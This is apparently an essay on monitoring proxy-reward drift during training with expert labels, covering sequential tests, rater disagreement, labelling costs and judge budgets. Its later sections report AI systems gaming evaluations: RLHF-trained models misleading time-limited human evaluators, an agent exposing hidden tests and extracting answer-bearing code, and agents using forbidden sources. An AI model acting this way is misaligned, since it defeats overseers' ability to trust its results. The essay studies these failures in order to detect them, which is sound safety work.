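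An e-process that starts at the first checkpoint with λ fixed at 0.9 has a related problem, because it loses nearly all its stake while the gap is small and has no time to recover. The developers could instead set aside a tenth of the opening stake for each checkpoint. Each tenth would have to grow 200-fold to trigger the alarm by itself. At a gap of 0.10, a tenth would grow that much within its checkpoint's 200 labels about 63% of the time. An ordinary one-sided test with a Bonferroni correction for ten looks would detect that gap 83% of the time. If the developers will look only ten times, with 200 labels each time, the corrected test is the better choice. The e-process is worthwhile when they want to stop labelling as soon as the evidence is clear, or to add checkpoints and labels after a worrying result.

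A third option combines the e-process with CUSUM by topping the stake up to 1 whenever it falls lower:

Mₙ = max(1, Mₙ₋₁) × [1 + λ(dₙ − 0.05)].

This is an example of an e-detector, which *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes as the largest stake among bettors who each started at a different time. Another version, named after Shiryaev and Roberts, adds all their stakes together. With topping up, an alarm at 20 no longer limits the chance of ever having a false alarm to 5%. It ensures only that false alarms are at least 20 labels apart on average. To guarantee an average of at least 2,000 labels between false alarms, the developers would set the alarm at 2,000. A gap of 0.10 would then take up to about 270 labels to trigger it.

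The test should also look for the right kind of change. Training is supposed to change the outputs, so a detector that responds to any difference will always go off. Zhou and colleagues applied such detectors to notes that an AI system had drafted for rheumatologists before and after a model update. The detectors flagged the update, even though many of the doctors thought it had improved the notes. One version of the method can still help experts investigate an alarm, because it has a language model propose yes-or-no questions about what has changed, such as whether a draft contains unnecessary information.

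### Late labels and repeated prompts

Training usually continues while experts work, so the policy may be one or two checkpoints further on when a label arrives. The total delay is the time needed to collect enough evidence plus the time experts take to label the outputs. Late labels don't invalidate an e-process if the developers process them in an order fixed in advance and choose each bet without knowing the label. But difficult outputs may take longer to judge, so updating the stake with whichever labels arrive first may bias the early evidence towards easy outputs. The developers can avoid this by waiting for the whole batch or by processing the labels in the order in which the outputs were drawn.

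Checkpoints are in some ways easier to monitor than deployed systems. Xie (2026) points out in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that real conversations depend on one another, because users respond to earlier answers and the model's tools and sources change. With a saved checkpoint, developers can draw prompts independently and generate every output from the same policy.

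They lose that advantage if they use the same prompts at every checkpoint. Suppose the proxy happens to overrate answers to the chosen prompts more than it does on average. The same sampling error then recurs at each checkpoint, and the e-process counts it as new evidence every time. It could eventually raise an alarm even though the gap across all prompts is below the limit. The developers can still use repeated prompts to compare two checkpoints, but the labels for the e-process should come from new prompts. If they label several answers to one prompt, they should average the results and treat the average as a single observation.

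### Drift in one stratum

A test on the average gap can miss drift in a small group of outputs. In one of Li's experiments, quality fell slightly for a single topic on a single criterion. A test that pooled the topics never detected it, even when the strong judge scored 30% of outputs. Separate tests for each topic detected it in 72% of streams at the same sampling rate.

If the developers test five strata separately, they can keep the overall false-alarm limit at 5% by raising each alarm threshold from 20 to 100. Detecting a gap of 0.10 within a stratum then takes about 165 labels from that stratum, or more than four checkpoints at 40 labels per checkpoint. Larger gaps need far fewer labels. At checkpoint 6 in the example, the top 1% of outputs by proxy score have a gap of 0.40, which would trigger an alarm after about 18 labels.

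## Disagreement among raters and the smallest measurable gap

The calculations so far treat expert scores as a true measure of quality, but two experts often score the same output differently. Some of this disagreement averages out as the sample grows. The rest sets the noise floor, the smallest gap that developers can distinguish from error and disagreement in the gold labels.

### Splitting the variation

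The score that rater j gives to output i can be written as

Yᵢⱼ = μ + b + oᵢ + rⱼ + eᵢⱼ.

Here μ is the policy's true average quality, and oᵢ is how far output i is above or below it. The term rⱼ is rater j's consistent leniency or harshness. The term eᵢⱼ covers rater j's slips on output i and any opinion rater j has about that output alone. The term b is any error that all raters share.

Suppose R raters take equal shares of n outputs, with K ratings per output. The average of all the scores then has variance

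σ_o²/n + σ_r²/R + σ_e²/(nK),

where each σ is the standard deviation of the matching term. Labelling more outputs reduces the parts due to outputs and one-off error, but only hiring more raters reduces σ_r²/R. The shared error b does not appear because it is the same in every label. It shifts the average, and no amount of labelling shrinks it.

In the ten-checkpoint example, gold scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. Suppose differences between outputs contribute a standard deviation of 0.15 and one-off rating error contributes 0.20 (0.15² + 0.20² = 0.25²). If raters don't differ consistently from one another, rating 200 outputs once each gives a standard error of 0.018, while rating 100 outputs twice each gives 0.021. A second rating of the same output reduces only the one-off error, whereas rating a new output also reduces the error from differences between outputs.

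One-off error also limits how much an automatic score can help. No score can predict a rater's slips, so its correlation with single ratings cannot exceed 0.15/0.25, or 0.6. The proxy in the example already reaches 0.6 at the start of training, so with this split, its apparent error on ordinary outputs is the raters' error. Prediction-powered inference can save at most 36% of the labels, however good the score is.

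Suppose some raters are also consistently more lenient than others, with a standard deviation of 0.10. With five raters, these differences contribute a standard error of 0.10/√5, or about 0.045, however many outputs each rater labels.

| Labelling plan | Standard error without lasting differences | Standard error with lasting differences of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 outputs rated once, 5 raters | 0.018 | 0.048 |
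| 100 outputs rated twice, 5 raters | 0.021 | 0.049 |
| 2,000 outputs rated once, 5 raters | 0.006 | 0.045 |
| 200 outputs rated once, 20 raters | 0.018 | 0.029 |

An error of 0.045 gives a margin of about ±0.09, nearly twice the gap of 0.05 that the developers will tolerate. Dividing the same 200 outputs among 20 raters narrows this margin far more than having five raters label ten times as many outputs.

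### One rating per output or several

Research on translation supports rating each output once. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators and used them to simulate smaller studies. They measured how often a repeated study would reproduce the significant differences between translation systems. For a fixed number of ratings, they recommend one rater per translation, though they warn that other tasks may have different noise patterns.

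In their data, one-off disagreements between raters also averaged out. When two raters ranked the systems on a single document, their rankings had an average correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese. Over all the documents both rated, the figures were 0.69 and 0.85.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) seems to support the opposite conclusion, since it found that, on a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item can make a comparison of two models more reproducible. This is probably because such studies often measure how well a model matches the majority or the spread of human answers on each item, and one rating isn't enough to estimate a spread. A spot check usually needs only an average, but developers who want to know which outputs raters disagree about do need several ratings of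 each.

Researchers have to keep track of who rated what. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled existing ratings to simulate comparisons between a good model and a worse one. One dataset had 350 conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the analysis ignored that each person had rated many items, and 0.045 when it took this into account. In another dataset, groups of people had rated comments in batches of 20. Allowing for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on some measures and to 1,000 on others.

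### Keeping the same raters

Lasting differences between raters matter less if the same people label every checkpoint. The developers fitted the mapping f to the panel's labels from the first checkpoint, so the calibrated proxy includes the panel's average leniency. Later gold labels from the same panel include the same leniency, so it cancels out of the proxy–gold gap.

If the panel changes between checkpoints, differences in leniency can again create a false gap. The average leniency of two panels of five typically differs by about 0.06, which is enough to push the apparent gap above the limit when nothing else has changed. With 200 labels at each of two checkpoints, the developers can detect a change in quality of 0.07 or more with 80% power if the panel stays the same, but only 0.19 or more if the panel is new.

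Each rater also has to label the same share of the outputs at every checkpoint. Suppose one rater scores outputs 0.10 higher than the others do, and labels 20% of them at one checkpoint and 60% at the next. Average quality then appears to rise by 0.04. When the developers repeat a prompt at two checkpoints, they should give both outputs to the same rater, who should not know which checkpoint each came from. Riley and colleagues strongly recommend this arrangement for comparing translation systems, because it also removes the effect of a rater being particularly strict about one kind of text.

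They only weakly recommend statistical normalisation, which rescales each rater's scores to the same average and spread. Normalising separately at each checkpoint of a training run would be a serious mistake, because it would give every checkpoint the same average and erase any drift.

Even in a stable panel, the raters' individual tastes do not average out. If two of the five raters dislike long answers and training makes answers longer, the panel's average score will fall further than the average across all experts would.

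### How far experts agree

Expert agreement on realistic work is often modest. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations compare models' work with an expert's on 220 tasks, with both unlabeled. A verdict counted as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the expert's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders was 1 minus the difference between their verdicts, and it averaged 70.8%. Two graders who chose by coin toss would average 50%, so the experts were less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. An automatic grader's agreement with the experts averaged 65.7%.

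*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a model's answer to a health question met a particular criterion. Most cases had two physicians, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

That may sound like good agreement, but physicians decided that the criterion was met 77% of the time. Two people who said yes at that rate at random would agree on about 65% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

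κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Here it is about (0.775 − 0.646)/(1 − 0.646), or 0.36. So roughly 36% of the variation in single labels reflects differences between cases, and the other 64% reflects disagreement about the same case. The running example has the same proportions.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variance to lasting differences between physicians, 15.8% to the criterion and 81.8% to the individual case. They describe the last share as case-specific noise, but their model has no separate term for an answer's quality, so that share must also include real differences between answers.

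The 2.4% matters because it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.066 in how often physicians say yes. Even with unlimited answers, the average of a random panel of five would have a margin of error of nearly ±0.06. Training raters can reduce such differences. In a set of school essays analysed in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), the average scores of two trained raters differed by only 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale.

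Agreement among raters may fall as the policy improves. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. In HealthBench, physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed on borderline ones. Part of that pattern is arithmetic, because an average rating near one half requires disagreement. A noise floor measured at the first checkpoint may therefore be too low for the last one.

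### Carelessness and differences of opinion

Two experts can disagree because one misread the answer or because they value different things. The developers can separate these causes by showing raters some of the same outputs again later. A rater will probably not repeat a misreading but should repeat a considered opinion. No physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate the two causes. They cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

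Some disagreement among raters comes from unclear questions. Disagreement was 28.0% on HealthBench prompts that physicians had tagged as missing context or ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% when the only uncertainty was real medical ambiguity and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Developers can therefore reduce some disagreement by giving raters fuller information, but probably not much of it, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

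Better instructions and a second reading can correct raters' mistakes, but they cannot resolve disagreement about what counts as good work. Suppose half of experts would score terse answers 0.8 and the other half 0.4. The average of 0.6 describes neither group, and a panel of five will always have more members from one group than the other. The developers need to decide whose opinion the gold label represents, recruit from that population and report scores by group where groups differ. Pushing the panel to agree would lower the measured noise without clarifying what the label should measure.

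### False positives in checks for rare failures

The earlier calculations for rare failures assumed that experts recognise every failure and never flag a sound output. Suppose 0.1% of outputs contain a dangerous error, and experts catch 90% of these but also flag 1% of sound outputs. Among 100,000 outputs, they would flag 90 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 sound outputs, so only about 8% of the 1,089 flags would mark actual failures.

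A sample of 200 outputs would then have an 89% chance of producing at least one flag but only an 18% chance of containing a failure. A developer who counted every flag as a failure would put the failure rate at about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

If the developers know the experts' error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula recovers the true failure rate, just as it does for a judge:

(0.01089 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001.

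When failures are this rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can make the corrected estimate very inaccurate. If the developers assume a false-positive rate of 1% but the true rate is 1.2%, they will estimate a failure rate of 0.32%, more than three times the true failure rate. If the true false-positive rate is 0.8%, their estimate will be negative. Measuring a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.2 points would take about 9,500 outputs already known to be sound.

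Adjudication is usually more practical. In a rare-failure check, a second expert reviews every flagged output, mixed with some unflagged ones, without knowing why each was chosen. If the second expert has the same error rates as the first and makes mistakes independently, they confirm 81 of the 90 real flags and only about 10 of the 999 false ones, so 89% of the confirmed flags are real. The gain is smaller if both experts find the same harmless outputs alarming. For example, if the second expert wrongly confirms 30% of the false flags, only about 21% of the confirmed flags are real.

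Reviewing only the flagged outputs also increases the number of missed failures. The first expert overlooked ten of the 100 failures and the second wrongly cleared nine more, leaving 81 confirmed. Second readings of randomly chosen unflagged outputs can show how often the first expert misses failures, although they will find few when failures are this rare.

For ordinary scoring, several experts can label each output separately and call in another to settle disagreements. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used this method to measure the reliability of its reviewers, three senior physicians who graded 159 model answers without seeing one another's judgements. It then compared each physician's grades with those of the other two, and a fourth physician decided wherever those two disagreed. Leaving a physician's own vote out of the reference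 prevents it from inflating that physician's score. But the adjudicator doesn't review answers on which everyone agrees, so errors shared by all the experts go uncorrected.

### Errors that all raters share

An error that raters share does little harm when developers compare checkpoints if it stays constant, because it cancels. It becomes dangerous when it grows as the policy learns what persuades people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this growth in two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in the other, a model wrote programs.

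The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers and gave them three minutes for each. They also hired 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after reinforcement learning. The correct labels came from answer keys and full sets of tests, which people prepared without time limits.

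Approval rose in every setting, while correctness barely improved. The table also gives the false-positive rate (how often evaluators approved wrong outputs) on questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | False positives before training | False positives after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
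| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors on the trained model's outputs, so a few gullible evaluators could not explain the result. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for their answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the tests evaluators made up on the spot. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few examples could be misled in the same way.

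An effect of this size could hide most of the drift in the running example, where the gap at checkpoint 10 is 0.10. If half of a policy's programs are wrong, a rise in the false positive rate from 29.6% to 47.9% adds about 0.09 to the average pass-or-fail label without any improvement in the programs. Adding raters would not help, because most of them would make the same mistake.

Researchers disagree about how often ordinary training has this effect. A group trying to build on the experiment found that its code had cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to fewer than 500 before showing them to the model, so the model could not have worked out the right answer to most questions. The reward models did not see the passages, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The code also cut short about 30% of the programming problems.

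The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose along with the reward. When they cut the passages again, accuracy was much lower but still did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result seems to have depended on more than the missing text. They tested only one of the three settings and used no human evaluators. In reply, the original team argued that cutting long inputs is common in training software and that many companies cannot afford to do otherwise. The team had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long source.

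The criticism seriously weakens the claim that standard training produces misleading policies, because a model that cannot see the passage has little to gain from trying to answer correctly. But it largely doesn't affect the human measurements. Evaluators who could see the passage still approved far more wrong answers after training, so a change in the policy can increase most raters' errors at once.

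To look for such a change, the developers need a better judgement than the ordinary gold label. They can take a random subset of the labelled outputs and have experts review it with no time limit, checking every source and running a full set of tests. The average difference between the careful scores and the ordinary ones estimates how much the ordinary labels overstate quality. If that difference has a standard deviation of 0.25, careful reviews of 40 outputs would detect an overstatement of 0.11 with 80% power. The test cannot find errors that the careful reviewers also make.

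### Re-rating old outputs

During a long run, raters may grow stricter as they learn the patterns in the policy's outputs, or more lenient as they get used to them. Developers can check for this by having raters rescore old outputs, much as they would use an anchor set to test an automatic judge.

Each comparison is noisy because it contains two one-off errors. With 20 old outputs, the estimated shift has a standard error of 0.063. Detecting a shift of 0.05 with 80% power would take about 250 old outputs, which is more than the total number of labels at one checkpoint.

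The developers can often do better by saving unlabelled outputs from the first checkpoint and having the panel score them alongside outputs from checkpoint 10, rather than relying on the old scores. Any general change in the panel's standards then affects both sets equally, so the difference between their scores still measures the change in quality. With 200 outputs from each checkpoint, the standard error of that difference is 0.025, the same as for the original comparison.

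Raters must not know which outputs are old. If they remember an answer, they may repeat their earlier score and hide a real shift. Using fresh outputs from the old checkpoint avoids this, but style is harder to disguise. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from files, but Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, and Claude often wrote in the first person. A rater who recognises the newer policy's style may score it by reputation.

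## The cost and speed of expert review

Larger panels, second opinions and careful re-reviews make gold labels more reliable but take more of the experts' time. An expert may need a few minutes to review a short answer and more than a day to review an agent's attempt to reproduce a research paper, so whether it is practical to collect 200 labels at every checkpoint depends on the type of output.

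### What one label costs

The best figures for professional work come from GDPval, in which experts compared models' reports, spreadsheets and other files with a professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders took an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a task, about a quarter of the 404 minutes it took to do the task. They estimated that a review cost $86, based on median US wages of about $47 an hour, which are probably too low for experts with an average of 14 years' experience. Each model produced three outputs for each of 220 tasks, and three experts graded each output. At over an hour per comparison, evaluating one model took about 2,000 hours, or a full working year.

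Research code takes even longer to review. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. In early trials, experts needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt. For a cost comparison, the researchers assumed 12 hours at a hypothetical $100 an hour, or $1,200.

Review times for ordinary code changes are harder to find. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly, and asked them to record how long each review took, but its write-up gives no average. The human solutions in that study changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with over 500 in METR's earlier study, so a single review time would not apply to both studies.

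An agent's trajectory, the full record of its actions, can fill the equivalent of dozens of pages. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes a review of 6,390 transcripts, the UK's AI Security Institute says that many transcripts from its tests are this long. At two minutes a page, an expert would need an hour to read 30 pages.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes per short answer and ten per program, and the evaluators approved many that were wrong. Five minutes is therefore an optimistic assumption for anything that needs checking. The table shows the cost of each kind of review at $100 an hour.

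| Output | Time per review | Basis | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 5 minutes | Assumption | $8 |
| Code change | 15 to 60 minutes | Assumption | $25 to $100 |
| Agent's trajectory | 1 hour | 30 pages at two minutes each | $100 |
| Professional report | 109 minutes | Measured by Patwardhan and colleagues | $182 |
| Reproduction of a paper | 12 hours | Estimate by Starace and colleagues | $1,200 |

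None of these figures comes from a company that sells labelling, which would have an interest in making it look cheap. However, the prices are not records of what anyone paid an expert.

The price of a review also leaves out preparation. *Judging the Judges* (2024) reports 26 hours of human annotation and $24 of model use for its final experiments. Trials left out of the paper took about another 50 hours, or two thirds of the total human time. Patwardhan and colleagues also had to interview, background-check, train and quiz their experts.

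### The bill for a whole run

The cost of labelling is

N × R × h × w + A × h_A × w_A,

where N is the number of outputs, R the number of raters per output, h the hours per review and w the hourly rate. The second term is adjudication: A is the number of outputs that go to another expert, who takes h_A hours for each at a rate of w_A.

In the ten-checkpoint example, experts label 200 outputs at each checkpoint, so N is 2,000. Suppose one expert reads each output, and a second expert, working at the same speed and rate of pay, reads the 10% that seem doubtful or dangerous.

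| | Five minutes per review | Two hours per review |
|---|---|---|
| First reviews | 167 hours | 4,000 hours |
| Second reviews | 17 hours | 400 hours |
| Total cost at $100 an hour | $18,300 | $440,000 |
| Total cost at $47 an hour | $8,600 | $207,000 |

An expert who has already studied a task should review the next output for it more quickly, which makes it tempting to label several outputs per prompt. Let a be the time needed to study the prompt and its files, and b the time needed to judge one output. One output per prompt costs a + b per label, and two cost a/2 + b. But if outputs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect of labelling two is 1.5, so the developers need 1.5 times as many labels for the same precision. The second output is worthwhile only if

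1.5(a/2 + b) < a + b,

which simplifies to a > 2b. With GDPval's 109 minutes, studying the task would have to take more than 73 of them.

### Labels that arrive late

Suppose the checkpoints are two days apart, and five experts each do six hours of careful reviewing a day. They would finish a checkpoint's labels in under four hours if each review took five minutes, but would need nearly 15 days, or 440 hours of combined work, if each took two hours. In the second case, the labels for checkpoint 1 would arrive after checkpoint 8, and the panel would still be working on checkpoint 2 when training ended.

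Late labels accurately describe an earlier checkpoint but miss any drift since then. In the example, the proxy–gold gap is 0.03 at checkpoint 6 and 0.10 at checkpoint 10. If labels take eight days, the latest result available at checkpoint 10 is the 0.03 from checkpoint 6, which is within the limit of 0.05 even though the current gap is twice that limit.

The developers would need 37 experts to keep up. If lasting differences between raters have a standard deviation of 0.10, a panel that large would also reduce the error those differences cause from 0.045 with five raters to about 0.016. But it would be harder to recruit 37 suitable people and keep them all for the whole run.

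With only five experts, the developers could cut the sample to the 27 outputs that the panel can review in two days. The margin of error on the gap would then be about ±0.075, before allowing for differences between raters. That margin is small enough to distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero, but not from the limit.

A better compromise is to draw 200 outputs in random order and have the panel finish the first 40 before starting the rest. Reviewing those 40 takes about three days and gives a margin of ±0.062. The panel should also start on each new checkpoint as soon as it is ready, even if older outputs are still waiting, because the newest policy is the one developers can still change easily.

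### Why a trajectory needs more than a final verdict

An agent can reach a correct result by forbidden means, and the result may not show it. PaperBench prohibited agents from using the original researchers' code. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses, checked the matches by hand, and gave a score of zero to the 10 of 646 runs in which the agent had used a forbidden source. A failed result can also mislead if the agent's tools broke. AISI's review found faults in tool use as well as refusals.

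METR (2026) showed how much the treatment of cheating can matter when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

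| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three estimates robust. Discarding the cheating runs left it with no data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions in response.

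Developers running a spot check have to choose between the same rules for scoring runs in which the agent cheated. Suppose a test suite passes 140 of 200 trajectories, and the agent cheated in 40 of those 140. If experts count the cheating runs as failures, the pass rate is 70% by the tests and 50% by the expert labels, a gap of 20 points. If they count them as successes, the gap is zero. If they discard them, the gap is also zero, because the tests were wrong only on the discarded runs, and both tests and experts pass 100 of the remaining 160. Developers should therefore count cheating as failure, define cheating in writing before training starts, and report how often it happened.

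The measured gap also depends on how much cheating the experts find. If they miss half of the 40 cases, the measured gap is 10 points. METR adds that it might become more worried if future models misbehave much less visibly, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

### Reading part of the output

Experts can save time by reading only a few segments of each trajectory. Suppose a trajectory takes two hours to read and divides into 20 equal segments, and an expert reads four of them at random. In 400 hours, experts can read 200 trajectories in full or a fifth of each of 1,000 trajectories. If 2% of trajectories contain a trick that appears in only one segment, both plans find four cases on average, so partial reading saves no time. If the trick appears in five segments, partial reading finds about 14 cases on average, while full reading still finds four.

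When a trick is confined to one part of a trajectory, experts can save time by reading only the segments likely to contain it, such as those where the agent opened the test files. But they will miss tricks that nobody expected, and may misunderstand an action without seeing what came before it. Experts should also read some trajectories from beginning to end, so that the developers can measure how much the shorter reviews miss.

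PaperBench gives a rough idea of how much partial review can miss. One version of the benchmark checks the agent's code without running it or looking at its results, which cuts the cost of automatic grading from $66 to about $10 per attempt. For OpenAI's o1 model, scores from this version had a correlation of only 0.48 with those from full grading, so they explained less than a quarter of the variance in the full scores.

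### Rubrics

A rubric breaks one large judgement into many small ones. PaperBench has 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria for its 20 papers, or about 416 per paper. Starace and colleagues kept splitting each criterion until they thought an expert who knew the paper could check it in under 15 minutes. Smaller questions are also easier to give to a model. The best-value judge, based on o3-mini, cost $66 to grade each attempt, about a twentieth of the estimated cost of an expert. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives it finds, was 0.83. It did much better at checking results (0.94) than at checking whether the code implemented a method correctly (0.72).

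Each rubric took several weeks and many tens of hours to write, with help from one of the paper's original researchers. If a rubric takes 40 hours to write and cuts each review from two hours to one, reviewers would have to label 40 outputs for the same prompt to recover the time spent writing it. A spot check with ten checkpoints might include only ten labeled outputs for a repeated prompt and one for a new prompt, so a general rubric for a whole type of task is more practical.

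Rubrics also direct experts' attention to faults that the rubric's writers expected. If the reward uses the same rubric, the policy has been learning to satisfy those criteria, and experts will be least likely to notice faults the rubric leaves out. An open question at the end about problems the criteria don't cover takes little time and gives experts a place to report them.

### Executable checks

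Running code takes minutes and no expert time. PaperBench reruns each attempt on a clean machine before grading, to separate results the code produces from numbers the agent wrote into its files. The agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes to run on average.

Tests can remove only part of a reviewer's work. In METR's *Research update towards reconciling slowdown with time horizons* (2025), reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make each of an agent's 15 code changes fit to merge. For the changes that had passed the tests, the average estimate was still 26 minutes, and none was below 15 minutes.

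A test can also reject a valid solution. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that tests from open-source projects may be too strict because developers wrote them to check one specific change, not every valid solution. An expert who relies on such a test will give a correct output a low score, which makes the proxy–gold gap look larger than it is.

When the test suite is itself the proxy, experts learn nothing new by running it again. They need tests that the policy has never been trained on, and they still have to read any code those tests don't cover.

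### Summaries and critiques written by a model

A model can read a long trajectory in seconds and show an expert where to look. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) tested this on 2,690 manually reviewed transcripts. The best model reviewers caught 80% to 90% of the runs with the problem behaviour they were looking for, while wrongly flagging 5% of the others.

Suppose 20 of 200 trajectories involve cheating, and a model catches 85% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. It flags 17 cheating trajectories and nine honest ones. At two hours each, experts can read those 26 in 52 hours instead of all 200 in 400 hours, but they miss three cases of cheating. In practice, this may save less time, because many of METR's examples came from models it had told to misbehave, and these were often obvious.

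*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a more elaborate procedure. Claude Fable drafted a rubric for each behaviour, and researchers corrected it by hand. They tried the rubrics on 100 random runs, checked cases the model flagged as severe, and compared the results with a small set of transcripts they had labelled themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed the severe cases as a sceptic. This second review can remove false alarms, but it can't find severe cases that the first model failed to flag. Only the hand-labelled transcripts can reveal those misses, and a small set will contain few of them.

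A model that helps experts review outputs is most dangerous when it misses the same faults as the proxy. Suppose an expert who reads the model's critique catches 95% of the serious faults it mentions and 40% of those it omits. At the start of training, the critiques mention 80% of serious faults, so the expert catches 84%. Training then favours faults that the proxy misses. If the model misses many of these too, the share its critiques mention might fall to 30%, and the expert would catch only 56.5%. If the true rate of serious faults also rose from 10% to 15%, the rate that experts report would barely change, going from 8.4% to 8.5%.

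A critic from another developer may help, but different models can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares specialised judging models with general language models, and its subtitle describes the specialised models as "Cheaper, Faster, and Wrong in the Same Places".

Using AI to speed up review can also make it less accurate, and may not save time. In *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025), GPT-4o reviewed 290 conference submissions in under two and a half hours for $104, but the similarity between its accepted papers and the conference's was only 38.6%. GPT-4o is now an old model, and human reviewers often disagree about papers too. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) recorded how long experts spent on GDPval tasks and found that those with AI help could take longer than those without it. Different people worked under the two conditions,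 and they were doing the tasks, not reviewing them, but the result is a reason to time AI-assisted reviews before budgeting for them to be faster.

To measure how much accuracy experts lose by seeing a critique first, the developers can have experts record a verdict on a random subset of outputs at every checkpoint before seeing the critique. The developers can then treat the assisted labels as another automatic score and use prediction-powered inference to correct them with the unassisted ones.

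### Dividing a budget between a judge and experts

The proxy has already scored the outputs as part of training, so its scores cost nothing extra. A separate judge has a price, and the developers have to decide how many of its scores to buy. Let n be the number of expert labels and M the total number of outputs that the judge scores, including those the experts label. The variance formula in the translation study by Gao and colleagues can be rearranged, for a single checkpoint, as

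σ²[(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/M],

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores and ρ is their correlation with the judge's. If an expert label costs c_e and a judge score costs c_j, the total cost is nc_e + Mc_j.

At the best split, an extra dollar reduces the variance by the same amount wherever the developers spend it. One more expert label reduces the variance by about σ²(1 − ρ²)/n², and one more judge score by about σ²ρ²/M². Dividing each by its price and setting the results equal gives

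M/n = √[ρ²c_e / ((1 − ρ²)c_j)].

The number of judge scores bought per expert label should grow with the square root of the price of an expert label divided by the price of a judge score. If judge scores become 100 times cheaper, developers should buy ten times as many per expert label.

Putting the best split back into the variance shows when the judge is worth buying at all. For a total budget C, the variance is σ²[√((1 − ρ²)c_e) + ρ√c_j]²/C, while spending everything on experts gives σ²c_e/C. The judge helps only if

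√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√(c_j/c_e) < 1.

If judge scores have a correlation of 0.3 with expert labels, each score has to cost less than about 1/42 as much as a label for the combination to give a more precise estimate than spending the same budget on labels alone. The limit is 1/9 at a correlation of 0.6 and about 2/5 at 0.9.

For short answers, almost any judge is cheap enough that the developers should choose one by its correlation with experts and largely ignore its price. The prices in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* range from about $0.01 to $4.11 per 1,000 pairs, where a pair appears to be one output and one criterion. Suppose a judge score costs $0.004, an expert label costs $8.33 and the correlation between them, ρ, is 0.6. If the budget is the price of 200 expert labels, the best plan is to buy about 197 labels and 6,700 judge scores, which gives the same precision as 302 expert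 labels alone. A free judge with the same correlation would raise that equivalent to only 312 labels, whereas a judge with a correlation of 0.7 at the original price would raise it to 376.

The judge's price matters much more for long research tasks. PaperBench estimates a cost per attempt of $66 for a judge and $1,200 for an expert. At the same assumed correlation of 0.6, the best use of $240,000 is about 170 expert labels and 544 judge scores. This is equivalent to 226 expert labels, compared with 200 if all the money went to experts. At a correlation of 0.3, it would be better to spend all the money on experts. A judge based on o1 cost $830 per attempt and had an F1 score of 0.84, only 0.01 above the $66 judge.

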